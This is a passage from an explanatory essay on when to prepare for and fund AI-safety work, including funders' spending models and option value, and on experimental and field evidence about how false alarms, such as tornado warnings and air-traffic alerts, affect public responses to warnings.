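Preparing for an unlikely early arrival also has a social downside. If AI has a 1 percent chance of coming soon, the work will look wasted in most of the other 99 percent of cases, and Cotton-Barratt thinks this puts people off doing it. Too much of this work could also suggest that AI is certainly coming soon. It "may look silly when the threat doesn't materialise on schedule", which would make it harder to get attention for AI that comes later. Cotton-Barratt thought people could guard against this. Ord is more worried in *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 Forethought essay, which observes that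 most people treat a named year as the moment when they may start complaining that nothing has happened.

### How fast to spend the money

Funders face a similar choice between spending now and letting their money grow. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022), written for the research organization Center on Long-Term Risk, models the best spending schedule for a hypothetical funder who wants artificial general intelligence (AGI) to go well. The funder controls all the money the effective altruism movement has set aside for AI risk, which the paper estimates at $4 billion. Each year the funder spends some on research and some on influence over AI developers, and the rest earns a return that starts at 20 percent and falls towards 8.5 percent.

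In the model, doubling a year's research spending produces only 23 percent more progress. Research loses about 3 percent of its value each year as it goes out of date, and influence loses half its value in under three years. The chance of success rises along an S-shaped curve as research and influence accumulate. In the middle case, it would be 10 percent if AGI arrived immediately. A computer then searches for the spending schedule with the best chance of success across all the dates when AGI might arrive.

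In Cook and Corlouer's model, the best schedules involve spending between 5 and 35 percent of capital a year over the rest of the 2020s, while the community was spending at most 3 percent. The rate is highest when the problem is hard and the median arrival date is 2030. Cook and Corlouer compare each schedule with spending a constant 4 percent a year.

| Improvement over spending 4% a year | Median arrival 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
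|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 38% | 18% | 12% |
| Medium problem | 39% | 15% | 12% |
| Hard problem | 12% | 6% | 2% |

The paper's discussion puts the gain in the middle case at about 30 percent, twice the figure in its table. Timing matters little for a hard problem with a distant date because the funder stays on the flat bottom of the S-curve, where no schedule helps much. The best schedules do 5 to 15 percent better than spending only each year's returns.

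Cook and Corlouer also added a "fire alarm", a reliable sign that AGI is about six months away. If the funder could then spend a tenth of the remaining money, the outcome improved by 36 percent. Surprisingly, the best rate of spending before the alarm was also higher than it was without an alarm, so expecting one was no reason to save more money.

The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook reports thinking about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". It largely leaves out research that other people would do anyway, which Cook and Corlouer consider its biggest weakness. It also assumes that spending can't delay AGI and that the returns to spending never change. Its starting capital was the movement's estimated $32.3 billion, more than half of which belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the next month.

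Later that November, Cook replaced the single guesses with ranges and let capital fall as well as rise. The best constant rate was then 4 to 6 percent a year, still more than the community was spending but close to the 4 percent schedule in the original comparison. The case for spending 20 or 30 percent a year therefore depends on being confident that AGI is near.

The question of when to spend effort also applies to computing power once the danger is only months away. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that has just automated software engineering and within 18 months could build AI that is better than top experts at nearly everything. Safety research done late in that period may be more productive, but it can't protect against earlier hazards. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) finds that if the extra computing power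 comes from customers, the laboratory should concentrate it early. Doing so cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent in a scenario that takes its risk figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

Gan's model favours that result by assuming that learning depends on the share of computing power that goes to safety, not the absolute amount. Computing power grows eightfold over the 18 months, so the same learning takes an eighth as much computing power at the beginning as at the end.

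### Too early or too late

A popular saying holds that with exponential growth, one acts either too early or too late. The journalist Ezra Klein recalled in 2023 that in the first weeks of Covid-19, lockdowns were clearly coming, yet anyone who told relatives to stock up on toilet paper "sounded like a loon". Kottke.org quotes the passage under the title *The Difficulty of Living in Exponential Time*.

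A quantity that doubles every three months doubles four times a year. One year before it reaches a dangerous level, it is therefore at a sixteenth of that level, or about 6 percent. Two years before, it is at 1/256. In general,

time left = doubling time × log₂(dangerous level ÷ present level).

If a quantity doubles every three months and a response takes a year, people have to start when the quantity is at about 6 percent of the dangerous level. If they wait until it is halfway there, they have three months left. A quantity that grew in a straight line from zero to the dangerous level over four years would already be at 75 percent with a year to go.

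The saying is therefore false if taken literally, because there is a right moment to start. That moment looks too early to anyone who judges by the present size of the problem. People may also misjudge the growth rate. Those who start at a sixteenth, expecting to have 12 months left, have eight if the true doubling time is two months and 16 if it is four, so they are unlikely to be exactly on time but can come close.

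Epidemics are the clearest case for acting early. People need to stop the outbreak itself, they know that isolating patients helps, and every delay leaves them with a larger outbreak to stop. *Mechanics of Pandemics* (2026) explains that if each patient infects R others on average, a delay of k generations of infection makes an outbreak about R^k times larger. With R at 3, a delay of four generations means 81 times as many cases. The case for a strong measure can also weaken with time. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) notes that a lockdown that would have contained a disease early on may no longer work once it has spread. Acting in time therefore means acting before most people agree, and *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* predicts that people who do this about AI will also look as if they are panicking.

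The analogy with AI is weaker because a capability that keeps doubling is not yet a harm, and often nobody knows the remedy. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that early work on future problems may produce safeguards that prove unworkable or unnecessary. It postpones work on some risks until there is more evidence, assuming that AI usually improves without large jumps.

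Growth may also stop. If a quantity levels off at ten times its present size, a danger that begins at 16 times never arrives. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to data on AI capabilities and found that the fastest growth was already over. Progress later that year was evidence against this finding, but the paper's point that very different curves fit the same data still holds. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) similarly concludes that, without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, local measurements can neither confirm runaway growth nor rule it out. A measured doubling time is therefore a good reason to prepare for a danger, but a poor basis for predicting when it will arrive.

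### Preparing to act

Economists use the term *option value* for the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. For example, there might be a 20 percent chance that a danger is real and will cause a $1 billion loss. Full protection costs $100 million. People can instead spend $10 million to prepare now and wait for a clear sign before buying the protection.

| Policy | Average cost |
|---|---|
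| Do nothing | $200 million |
| Buy full protection now | $100 million |
| Prepare, and the sign always comes in time | $30 million |
| Prepare, and the sign comes in time half the time | $120 million |

Preparing is better as long as the sign comes in time in at least 61 percent of the cases where the danger is real. Otherwise, putting full protection in place at once is better. With a three-month doubling time, a sign that appears at a sixteenth of the dangerous level gives a year's notice, so the preparations must allow a response within a year.

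In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock apply this reasoning to AI law. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but to build up regulators, collect information from AI companies, protect whistleblowers and develop the ability to test models. Institutions take years to build, so a government that waits for certainty will lack the means to act. Bullock (2026) presents this as an alternative to both industry self-regulation and requiring developers to prove safety in advance. Winter and Bullock say their measures would barely burden companies, but this is more plausible for whistleblower protection than for the mandatory testing they also mention.

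In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, describes following a similar course. In 2023 and 2024, he recalls, the company could see that AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but not what form the risk would take or how to test for it. Early laws might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real danger, so Anthropic supported transparency laws first. In June 2026, after its Mythos Preview model had shown that AI could threaten computer security, Amodei called for mandatory outside testing and for government power to block releases. He also worried that policymakers were at least a year behind. Waiting may have allowed better-aimed rules, but it also made them late. Amodei has an interest in this account, since stricter early laws would have bound Anthropic.

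Waiting has much less value when the harm would remove the chance to respond. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of a group that uses moderately advanced AI to seize power. More capable AI might have helped prevent this, but by the time it arrived, the group would control it. Ord doubts that waiting will settle much, because uncertainty about when AI will transform the world is likely to last until it does.

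### The advice of 2014 and 2015, seen from 2026

Ord's 2014 essay relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. Among leading AI researchers, the median was 2050. Neither date has arrived, and Ord's own median for AI that transforms the world was still 2038 in *Broad Timelines*. But that was only 12 years away, compared with 26 for the survey's median, and Ord gave a one-in-five chance that such AI would arrive within five years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, gives a median of 2030 for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. According to Amodei, AI was already writing most of the code at major AI companies by June 2026.

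These newer estimates change the result of Cotton-Barratt's growth model, which had favoured later work. With its other input unchanged, the model favours work on early AI once the chance of AI by 2035 exceeds one in four. Kokotajlo gives a 63 percent chance before early 2033. Ord gives a 20 percent chance before 2031 and a 50 percent chance before 2038, which almost certainly puts the chance by 2035 above one in four. According to both models, in hindsight, people in 2015 should have worked on early AI.

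Cotton-Barratt's advice has therefore held up best. It asked people to take an unlikely early arrival seriously and didn't depend on the experts' dates being right. Ord's advice has held up better than its timetable might suggest. The essay recommended about a decade of growth and course setting before a shift to specific research, which would have put the shift around 2024. Nearsightedness was a real problem in 2014 because the transformer, the design behind today's language models, didn't exist yet, and anyone working on the safety of particular systems had to guess what those systems would be like. Meanwhile, Ord reports, AI governance grew from an idea that few people understood into a field with hundreds of practitioners.

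The weakest part of the 2014 essay is its picture of careers that move from movement building to technical work over several decades. People who planned on that schedule may have too little time left for the technical work. Judging the essay more firmly would require knowing how much the safety research of 2015 contributes to the methods in use now. When the Effective Altruism Forum featured the essay again in January 2026, it asked whether more of the past decade's effort should have gone to growth and less to research. Readers offered only impressions. One thought more should have gone to growth because the movement was still short of talent and power.

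Current advice depends on what a person can contribute. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) concludes that researchers who can start immediately probably do most to prevent an AI takeover by preparing for AI research to be fully automated by 2027. Funders do more by planning for automation around 2035, because they need time to find good uses for their money. Ord thinks people in the field now neglect projects that take five years or more. Even with a one-in-five chance that AI transforms the world first, a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps 80 percent of its expected value.

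One reader of *broad timelines* replied that work that assumes AI will arrive early usually stays useful if it arrives late, while work that assumes a late arrival is less useful if AI arrives early. If that is right, preparing too soon wastes less than Cotton-Barratt's critics of "silly" early work think.

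## Experiments on how people respond after false alarms

Psychologists and economists have given some people more false alarms than others and observed what they did next, to measure how quickly people stop responding to a source whose warnings are sometimes wrong.

### Cancelled shocks and unreliable alarms

Shlomo Breznitz, a University of Haifa psychologist who wrote a 1984 book on the cry-wolf effect, threatened laboratory participants with painful shocks and then cancelled the shocks. According to Nautilus, each false alarm made the warning system seem less trustworthy.

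People can lose trust in an alarm and still act on it, so later researchers measured action as well. Bliss (1993), in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, gave 138 students a task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 percent were true. About 90 percent of the students answered alarms at roughly the rate at which the alarms were true, so when three in four were false, they answered about one in four. Psychologists call this *probability matching*. The other 10 percent answered all or none. The urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the task made only a modest difference. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) published the same 90–10 split in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*.

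Matching how often you answer alarms to how often they are true wastes money, though it sounds reasonable. Suppose answering an alarm costs $1, ignoring a true one costs $10, and a quarter of alarms are true. Someone who always answers pays $1 per alarm, and someone who never answers pays $2.50 on average. Someone who answers a quarter of the time pays about $2.13, more than twice the cost of always answering.

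People who match their response rate to the share of warnings that are true still respond more often than Roulston and Smith's simplest assumption implies. If the shepherd boy in their example warned whenever the chance of a wolf was at least 10 percent, 55 percent of his warnings would be true, so villagers who matched would come 55 percent of the time instead of 10. With matching, the boy's best threshold for warning would be about 37 percent instead of 59.

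### Salting the roads

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested whether forecasters can get people to heed warnings again by issuing fewer of them. They recruited 388 psychology students and analysed data from 354, excluding those who gave odd temperature estimates or salted every night. Each student ran an imaginary road maintenance company for 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worth the money whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20 percent. Students who did well earned a few real dollars.

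A computer aid advised groups of students to salt once the chance of frost reached 10, 20, 30 or 40 percent, depending on the group. Some students also saw the probability itself, and a control group saw only the forecast temperature. LeClerc's doctoral thesis, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), gives the full figures. A compliance score of 1.00 means students agreed with the aid no more often than people who had never seen its advice.

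| Aid recommends salt at | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations in 60 nights | 56 | 45 | 30 | 15 |
| Share that were false alarms | 68% | 64% | 60% | 53% |
| Freezing nights without a recommendation, out of 18 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| Compliance, advice only | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.10 | 0.99 |
| Compliance, advice and probability | 1.06 | 1.20 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Expected nightly cost of obeying the aid | $963 | $920 | $963 | $1,138 |
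| Expected nightly cost of students' choices, advice only | $1,084 | $1,050 | $1,033 | $1,042 |
| Expected nightly cost of students' choices, advice and probability | $1,028 | $991 | $994 | $997 |

Later accounts of this experiment seem to disagree because they compare different false-alarm rates. Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) stresses that students followed the advice less when 68 percent of recommendations were false alarms than when 64 percent were. Averaged over both kinds of forecast, compliance was indeed lower at 68 percent (1.05 versus 1.16), a statistically significant difference. LeClerc and Joslyn's own summary correctly stresses that reducing false alarms slightly did not significantly affect compliance. Among students who saw only advice, the scores were 1.11 at 64 percent and 1.10 at 60 percent. The Society for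 Risk Analysis' *Bad weather warnings most effective if probability included, new research suggests* presents the study as the first evidence that false alarms contribute to people ignoring weather warnings, but this fits only the comparison with the aid that had the highest false-alarm rate.

Students who received that aid's advice without a probability spent $1,084 a night, the same as the control group. They would have spent $963 if they had followed it. In an earlier version of the task, where about 60 percent of recommendations were false alarms, students followed the aid for an average of three nights before giving up on it.

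Students were sensible to ignore the 40 percent aid, however. It produced the fewest false alarms but gave no warning before 11 of the 18 frosts, and students did better by overriding it. They still gave it the highest average trust rating of the four aids, 2.76 out of 6. Judged by trust ratings alone, the best aid would have been the one whose advice influenced no one.

Adding the probability to the advice worked better than cutting false alarms. At the 20 percent threshold, it raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and cut the expected cost from $1,050 a night to $991. Advice alone closed about a fifth of the gap between the control group and perfect obedience, while advice with a probability closed more than half. Trust also rose, but the increase was not statistically significant.

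LeClerc found one exception in earlier versions of the task, where salting was worthwhile from a 17 percent chance of frost. When the chance was between 17 and 23 percent, students who saw the probability salted less often than students who saw only a temperature. This matters for warnings of unlikely disasters because a low probability can make a sensible precaution look unnecessary.

### Advice or odds

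*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) reports a similar result from an economic experiment at another university. In the experiment, 240 students played 100 rounds of a game in which they could pay to avoid a possible loss of 100 tokens. Protection cost 25 tokens for half the players and 75 for the rest. The chance of a loss changed every round but averaged 50 percent, so without a forecast the best policy was always to buy protection at 25 tokens and never to buy it at 75. Bolton and Katok call this the status quo action. The opposite choice, the "siren" action, makes sense only when the forecast for that round favours it.

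Players saw the probability of a loss, plain advice on what to do, both, or neither. This table gives the range across the two prices.

| How often players took the right action | No forecast | Advice only | Probability only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the status quo action was right | 70–77% | 86–87% | 78–81% | 83% |
| When the siren action was right | 22–28% | 62–68% | 88–94% | 82–91% |

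Plain advice was better at keeping players on the status quo action, while probabilities were much better at getting them to switch to the siren action. This was partly because of how players reacted to errors. Each earlier error cut the odds that a player would take the siren action when it was right by about 9 percent for those who saw only advice and about 5 percent for those who saw the probability. Errors had no such effect on the status quo action. Bolton and Katok infer that people who lose faith in a forecast do what they would have done without one.

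This effect was broader than the one in the fable, because Bolton and Katok counted a forecast as an error if a loss followed reassurance or if no loss followed a warning. If the probabilities were evenly spread, as their calculations imply, about nine in ten errors in the game with expensive protection were losses after reassurance. In the game with cheap protection, nine in ten were false alarms, but players reacted by buying protection even when the forecast was reassuring. False alarms therefore lead to complacency mainly where people habitually do nothing, as they do about most distant dangers.

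In a second experiment with 118 players, Bolton and Katok explained to some players how they had worked out the advice. The explanation weakened the effect of past errors by about two-fifths, and showing players the probability weakened it by nearly two-thirds. This partly supports Mackie's view that people who understand a failed alarm stay more willing to respond to the next one. But players who got the explanation were not significantly more likely to take the right action. The explanation also covered only the general method, not why any particular forecast had failed.

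### How much damage, and for how long

Recording only whether people acted misses smaller changes in how they respond. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel instead asked 2,000 people in Britain how much they would pay for protection (*False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, 2024). In each of the ten seasons of an online game, players had 500 points, worth £5, and would lose them all if the season was extreme and they had not bought protection. They saw the forecast chance of an extreme season, with a warning if it was 60 percent or more. The computer later picked one season to determine their payment.

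For the first nine seasons, one group received accurate forecasts and another received forecasts that often exaggerated the danger. The accurate group had false alarms in 13 percent of seasons and the other group in 48 percent, which gives false alarm ratios of 25 and 58 percent. In the tenth season, everyone received an accurate forecast. After a warning, the accurate group offered an average of 330 points for protection and the group with many false alarms offered 305, a difference of 8 percent, or a fifth of a standard deviation.

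Offers fell less than the forecasts' record justified. Only 42 percent of the exaggerated system's warnings had been followed by an extreme season. A player who went by that record alone and had no particular dislike of risk would have offered about 211 points. By the same reasoning, the accurate group should have offered 373. Players overvalued the exaggerated system, perhaps because nine seasons are too few to be sure and the forecast still showed a high probability. The probability on the screen influenced payments more than the history of false alarms did.

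False alarms in the first three seasons reduced payments in the tenth about as much as false alarms in the last three. Hembach-Stunden and her colleagues conclude that trust in a warning doesn't return once people have lost it, but the game took ten minutes on average, so it didn't test whether trust returns over a longer period.

A third group had forecasts that often failed to warn. Its members offered more for protection than the accurate group did, both with a warning (349 points versus 330) and without one (202 versus 170). The salting students may have reacted in the same way to the aid that missed most frosts, since they could salt against its advice.

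People may also fail to foresee how many false alarms they will get when they choose a warning signal. In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026) told 207 participants the error rates of various signals and asked what they would pay for each. Protection cost $5 and prevented a $20 loss. If the chance of the loss is 10 percent, a perfect signal is worth $1.50 to someone who only wants to maximize average earnings. A signal that also sounds in 20 percent of safe cases is worth 60 cents, while one that misses 20 percent of dangerous cases is worth $1.20. False alarms reduce the signal's value more here because safe cases are nine times as common as dangerous ones.

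Participants didn't allow enough for this. They overpaid for poor signals, underpaid for good ones and seemed to treat the two kinds of error as interchangeable. When harm was unlikely, they gave too little weight to false alarms. This suggests that people could agree to a sensitive alarm system in advance and then be annoyed by the false alarms they were told to expect.

### Warnings about AI

Experiments on AI warnings have so far tested people's first reaction to a message, without waiting to see whether the warning comes true. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of human extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions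 about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none.

Headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, the headlines lowered ratings of how much those harms would matter by 0.42 points out of ten, which narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. In the larger third experiment, those ratings rose by 0.11 points, which was not statistically significant. Participants in every group thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe.

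This is good evidence against the idea that reading one frightening article makes people worry less about other dangers. It is weaker evidence about politics, because participants could rate every danger highly, but parliaments have limited time and funders have limited money.

Extinction warnings may leave people's other worries intact partly because they don't move people much. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents and found that extinction was the weakest theme for mobilizing people in every demographic group. Jobs and children were the strongest themes.

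Naming an early date seems to do little to create urgency, and it makes the forecast more likely to be visibly wrong. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) describes a study in which the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly gave 2,440 American adults different forecasts of when AI would transform the economy, with dates from 2026 to 2060. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about their jobs but did not meaningfully change when they expected job losses or how much they supported government measures such as retraining.

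No experiment appears to have tested what happens to people's beliefs when the date given in an AI prediction passes without the predicted event, or whether people take an AI warning more seriously when it includes a probability. The results from salting and token games suggest that a probability would help, but LeClerc's exception suggests that "a 5 percent chance" could also reassure people who ought to act.

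### From sixty nights to one decade

Taken at face value, the laboratory results mean that one false alarm does little harm. In Bolton and Katok's game, a player with a 62 percent chance of following advice to take the siren action would have about a 60 percent chance after one more error. In the British game, about three extra false alarms cut payments by 8 percent. If warnings about AI or pandemics worked the same way, Grace would be right that people can warn more freely without doing much harm.

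But a laboratory alarm comes from an anonymous computer, costs the participant pennies and is over in seconds. It doesn't disrupt anyone's plans, and no newspaper will mention it years later. Real alarms can be far more upsetting. In July 2020, workers accidentally set off a siren in Carnation, a town of about 2,000 people in Washington State, announcing that the dam upstream had failed. Traffic jammed the roads, and one resident, Collienne Becker, turned back and waited at home, expecting to die. Seven more false alarms followed in under four years. Nautilus reports that the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and found that nobody else was coming. Becker said she would now wait and try to find out whether an alarm was real, but the director of the local senior centre said the false alarms had left the centre better prepared.

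Most people in Carnation could also see what their neighbours were doing, unlike participants who make decisions alone at a computer. If neighbours copy one another, an evacuation site could end up empty because each person trusts warnings slightly less, or full because a few people are confident enough to go.

Repetition also limits the experiments. Someone who has seen 29 false alarms and 16 correct ones can estimate how reliable the warnings are, but someone who has seen one warning fail in a decade has to judge by the warner's reasons, reputation or friends. LeClerc also cites evidence that people who learn about a rare event from experience think it less likely than people who read its probability. Ten years without the event could therefore make people take a warning less seriously, even if nobody thinks of it as a false alarm.

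None of these alarm experiments includes an early warning that comes true, which is their most serious gap. Each frost warning covers a single night, so if no frost comes that night, the warning was wrong. A better experiment would warn players of a loss within five rounds, impose the loss in the eighth, and measure how many had dropped their protection by then. It could also compare players who are told in round six why the loss is late with players who are told nothing.

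A follow-up to Menon and Zhang's survey could test the effect of missed dates on a more realistic timescale. They ran the survey in March 2024, according to ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*, and 2026, the earliest date they gave people, is almost over. They could ask the same people whether they still believe forecasts about AI, and compare those who read "2026" with those who read "2060". But many will have forgotten a single message from nearly three years ago, so finding no difference would not show that missed dates are harmless.

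## Field evidence from tornado, air traffic and military alerts

Tornado warnings probably provide the best natural test of the cry-wolf effect. People who ignore one can die, a risk that laboratory games cannot reproduce. From 1996 to 2004 the US National Weather Service issued about 3,500 tornado warnings a year, and roughly three in four were false alarms. That share varies from place to place, so researchers can check whether people respond less, or die more often, where false alarms are more common.

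### Deaths where warnings often fail

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter used regression to compare casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004, holding other factors constant. When the local false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher and expected injuries 14 to 32 percent higher, depending on how they defined the local area and how far back they counted false alarms.

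Sutter and Simmons (2010) reported smaller figures in a later analysis, *The Socioeconomic Impact of Tornadoes*. They calculated the false-alarm ratio from all the warnings in the same state over the previous 12 months. An increase of one standard deviation, or 11.7 percentage points, was associated with 10 percent more deaths and 9 percent more injuries. Tornadoes were killing about 59 Americans a year, so on this estimate, cutting the ratio from 74 to about 63 percent would save about five lives a year.

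These figures depend on very few storms, because only 347 of almost 21,000 tornadoes killed anyone, and 41 caused half of all the deaths. In the same regression, warnings that came 6 to 10 minutes ahead cut deaths by 51 percent compared with no warning, but those that came 16 to 20 minutes ahead were associated with 57 percent more deaths. Sutter and Simmons think a handful of unusually lethal tornadoes produced this increase. One of them killed 30 people in Saragosa, Texas, in 1987. The warning came 22 minutes ahead, but many residents watched Spanish-language television networks that did not broadcast it.

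Differences in television coverage may also distort the estimated effect of false alarms. In *Broadcast Meteorology and Tornado Fatalities*, Simmons and Sutter (2012) found that casualties differ systematically between television markets. If some areas with many false alarms also have poor storm coverage, a regression could wrongly attribute deaths due to poor coverage to the false alarms.

False alarms waste time as well as reducing trust. Sutter and Simmons estimate that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings. They value that time at $3.02 billion, compared with $445 million for the lives lost. The estimate of hours is an upper limit because it assumes that everyone stops what they are doing until the warning ends. In October 2007 the Weather Service stopped warning whole counties and began to outline the likely path of each storm, which cut the warned area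 by 70 to 75 percent in tests. If half the public responds to warnings, the change saves about $1 billion a year. It reduces the cost of each false alarm without missing any more tornadoes. Roulston and Smith's model leaves out this option because it treats the cost of responding as fixed.

### What people say they did

Casualty records don't show whether anyone took shelter. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 residents of 17 counties within weeks of a tornado or a tornado warning and asked what they had done. When a county's false alarm ratio was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a resident had taken any protective action were about 18 percent lower. That would reduce the share of people who acted from 60 percent, for example, to about 55 percent. This drop is about half what Bliss's probability matching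 would predict.

Most people underestimated how often their local warnings were false alarms. About 65 percent rated the frequency at 1 or 2 on a scale of 10, although the actual false alarm ratio was above 50 percent in most of the counties. Their ratings also did not predict whether they acted on warnings. Perhaps people grow less alarmed by sirens without keeping count of the false alarms.

Some of the apparent cry-wolf effect may instead be the effect of seeing a tornado. Trainor and colleagues averaged the false alarm ratio over three years that included the year of the event. In a county with few warnings, a tornado that touched down would have lowered the ratio and also given residents a good reason to act. The sample is also weaker than the 804 interviews suggest, because they covered only 17 counties and the ratio could take only 17 values.

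A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect in four online surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, where most tornado deaths occur. The false alarm ratio in a respondent's county did not predict whether that person reported taking action after an alert. As in the telephone survey, people thought their warnings were much more accurate than they were, putting the false alarm ratio at 39 percent on average when it was about 87 percent.

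Respondents who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had acted, and so were those who thought alerts were accurate. This may be because people who follow the weather closely notice more false alarms, value the alerts more and take shelter more often. Asked how a false alarm would affect them, 58 percent agreed that they would be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow directions, and 38 percent agreed that they would second-guess it.

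In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) examined trust, which is supposed to link false alarms to inaction. People who thought the warning system made many errors trusted the Weather Service less, and people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would protect themselves in an imagined tornado. Missed events damaged trust too, so forecasters can't protect their reputation just by warning less. The 2013 conference version describes an internet survey of 4,006 people in tornado-prone regions. But a survey taken at one time can't show whether the distrust or the perception of errors came first. People who already distrust a government agency may remember more of its mistakes.

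### Why the tornado studies disagree

The studies measured different things.

| Study | Sample | False alarms measured by | Outcome | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutter and Simmons | Almost 21,000 tornadoes, 1986–2004 | State records, previous 12 months | Deaths and injuries | More casualties |
| Trainor and colleagues | 804 people, 2008–2010 | County records, three years | Action reported within weeks | Less action |
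| Lim and colleagues | 4,162 people, 2016 | County records, five years | Action recalled from a past alert | No effect |
| Ripberger and colleagues | Large regional survey | People's impressions | Response to an imagined warning | Less trust and less response |

The margins of error in Lim and colleagues' surveys exclude the 18 percent drop that Trainor and colleagues found. In two of the surveys, a false-alarm ratio 10 points higher changed the odds of acting by somewhere between −3 and +15 percent. In the other two, the range was −6 to +13 percent. These ranges are narrow enough to count against the explanation that Lim and colleagues found no effect because their counties were too alike, although about 30 percent of respondents lived in counties where every tornado warning in five years had been a false alarm.

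Memory and timing are better explanations. Lim and colleagues asked about an alert that could have been years old, and the county's record could include false alarms that came after it. If respondents misremembered what they did, or acted before most of the false alarms, the survey would miss a real effect. The surveys also covered different people. Lim and colleagues note that the telephone study left out residents of mobile homes, where 43 percent of tornado deaths occur, while their own surveys included about a thousand. Warnings had changed as well. Most of the tornadoes in the casualty studies struck when a false alarm covered a whole county, typically about 1,000 square miles.

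The evidence suggests a real but modest cry-wolf effect. The casualty studies and the telephone survey both support this conclusion despite having different weaknesses, and neither suggests that most people stop listening to warnings. More than a few people in the southeastern counties still take shelter despite the false alarms.

### Fewer false alarms, more missed tornadoes

Forecasters have already acted on the belief that false alarms kill people. In 2011, tornadoes devastated parts of Alabama and the city of Joplin, Missouri. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, almost 80 percent of warnings in Birmingham, Alabama, had been false, and the forecaster James Spann had "no doubt" that this killed people. Research suggests that Weather Service staff then began to wait for stronger evidence before issuing a warning,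 in effect raising the warning threshold. Under Roulston and Smith's model, a higher threshold is better for an impatient audience.

Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service*, report that the Weather Service met its goal of keeping the false alarm ratio at or below 71 percent in nine of 12 years. Over the same period, it consistently missed its goals of detecting 72 percent of tornadoes and giving 13 minutes' notice. Detection and advance notice both got worse after 2011. Bewley and colleagues could not establish the cause, but they cite research showing fewer warnings, more tornadoes without one and less time to take shelter, which fits a higher threshold for issuing warnings.

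It is unclear whether this saved lives. Simmons and Sutter's 2009 paper found that false alarms and lead time affect casualties about equally, so giving up lead time to reduce false alarms would bring no gain. Lim and colleagues advise forecasters who are undecided to issue the warning. In the policy's favour, average notice for the most damaging tornadoes has stayed above the 13-minute goal since 2008, so the loss of notice has mainly affected warnings for weaker storms, which seldom kill. But Bewley and colleagues found that the Weather Service doesn't assess how its warnings affect what people do, so more than a decade after forecasters began to avoid false alarms, the agency still can't say whether the public has become more responsive.

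### Air traffic controllers

Air traffic controllers use software that alerts them when two aircraft seem likely to come too close. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 alerts at five American centres and judged 47 percent of the alerts false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore a true alert or respond to it late.

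The journal version, *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, covers 495 alerts and reports a false-alert rate of 28 to 58 percent. Controllers at the centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true. Someone who answers fewer alarms after many false ones may have stopped listening, or may have learned to tell which alarms matter. Counting only responses would make both look like a cry-wolf effect.

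Controllers can make the distinction because they have the same radar picture as the software. They had often told a pilot to change course before the alert sounded, and they relied on the alert more when a conflict was hard to visualize. A family in a basement at night has no such picture, so the result is weak evidence about public warnings. It is even weaker evidence about early warnings of distant dangers, which nobody can check on a screen.

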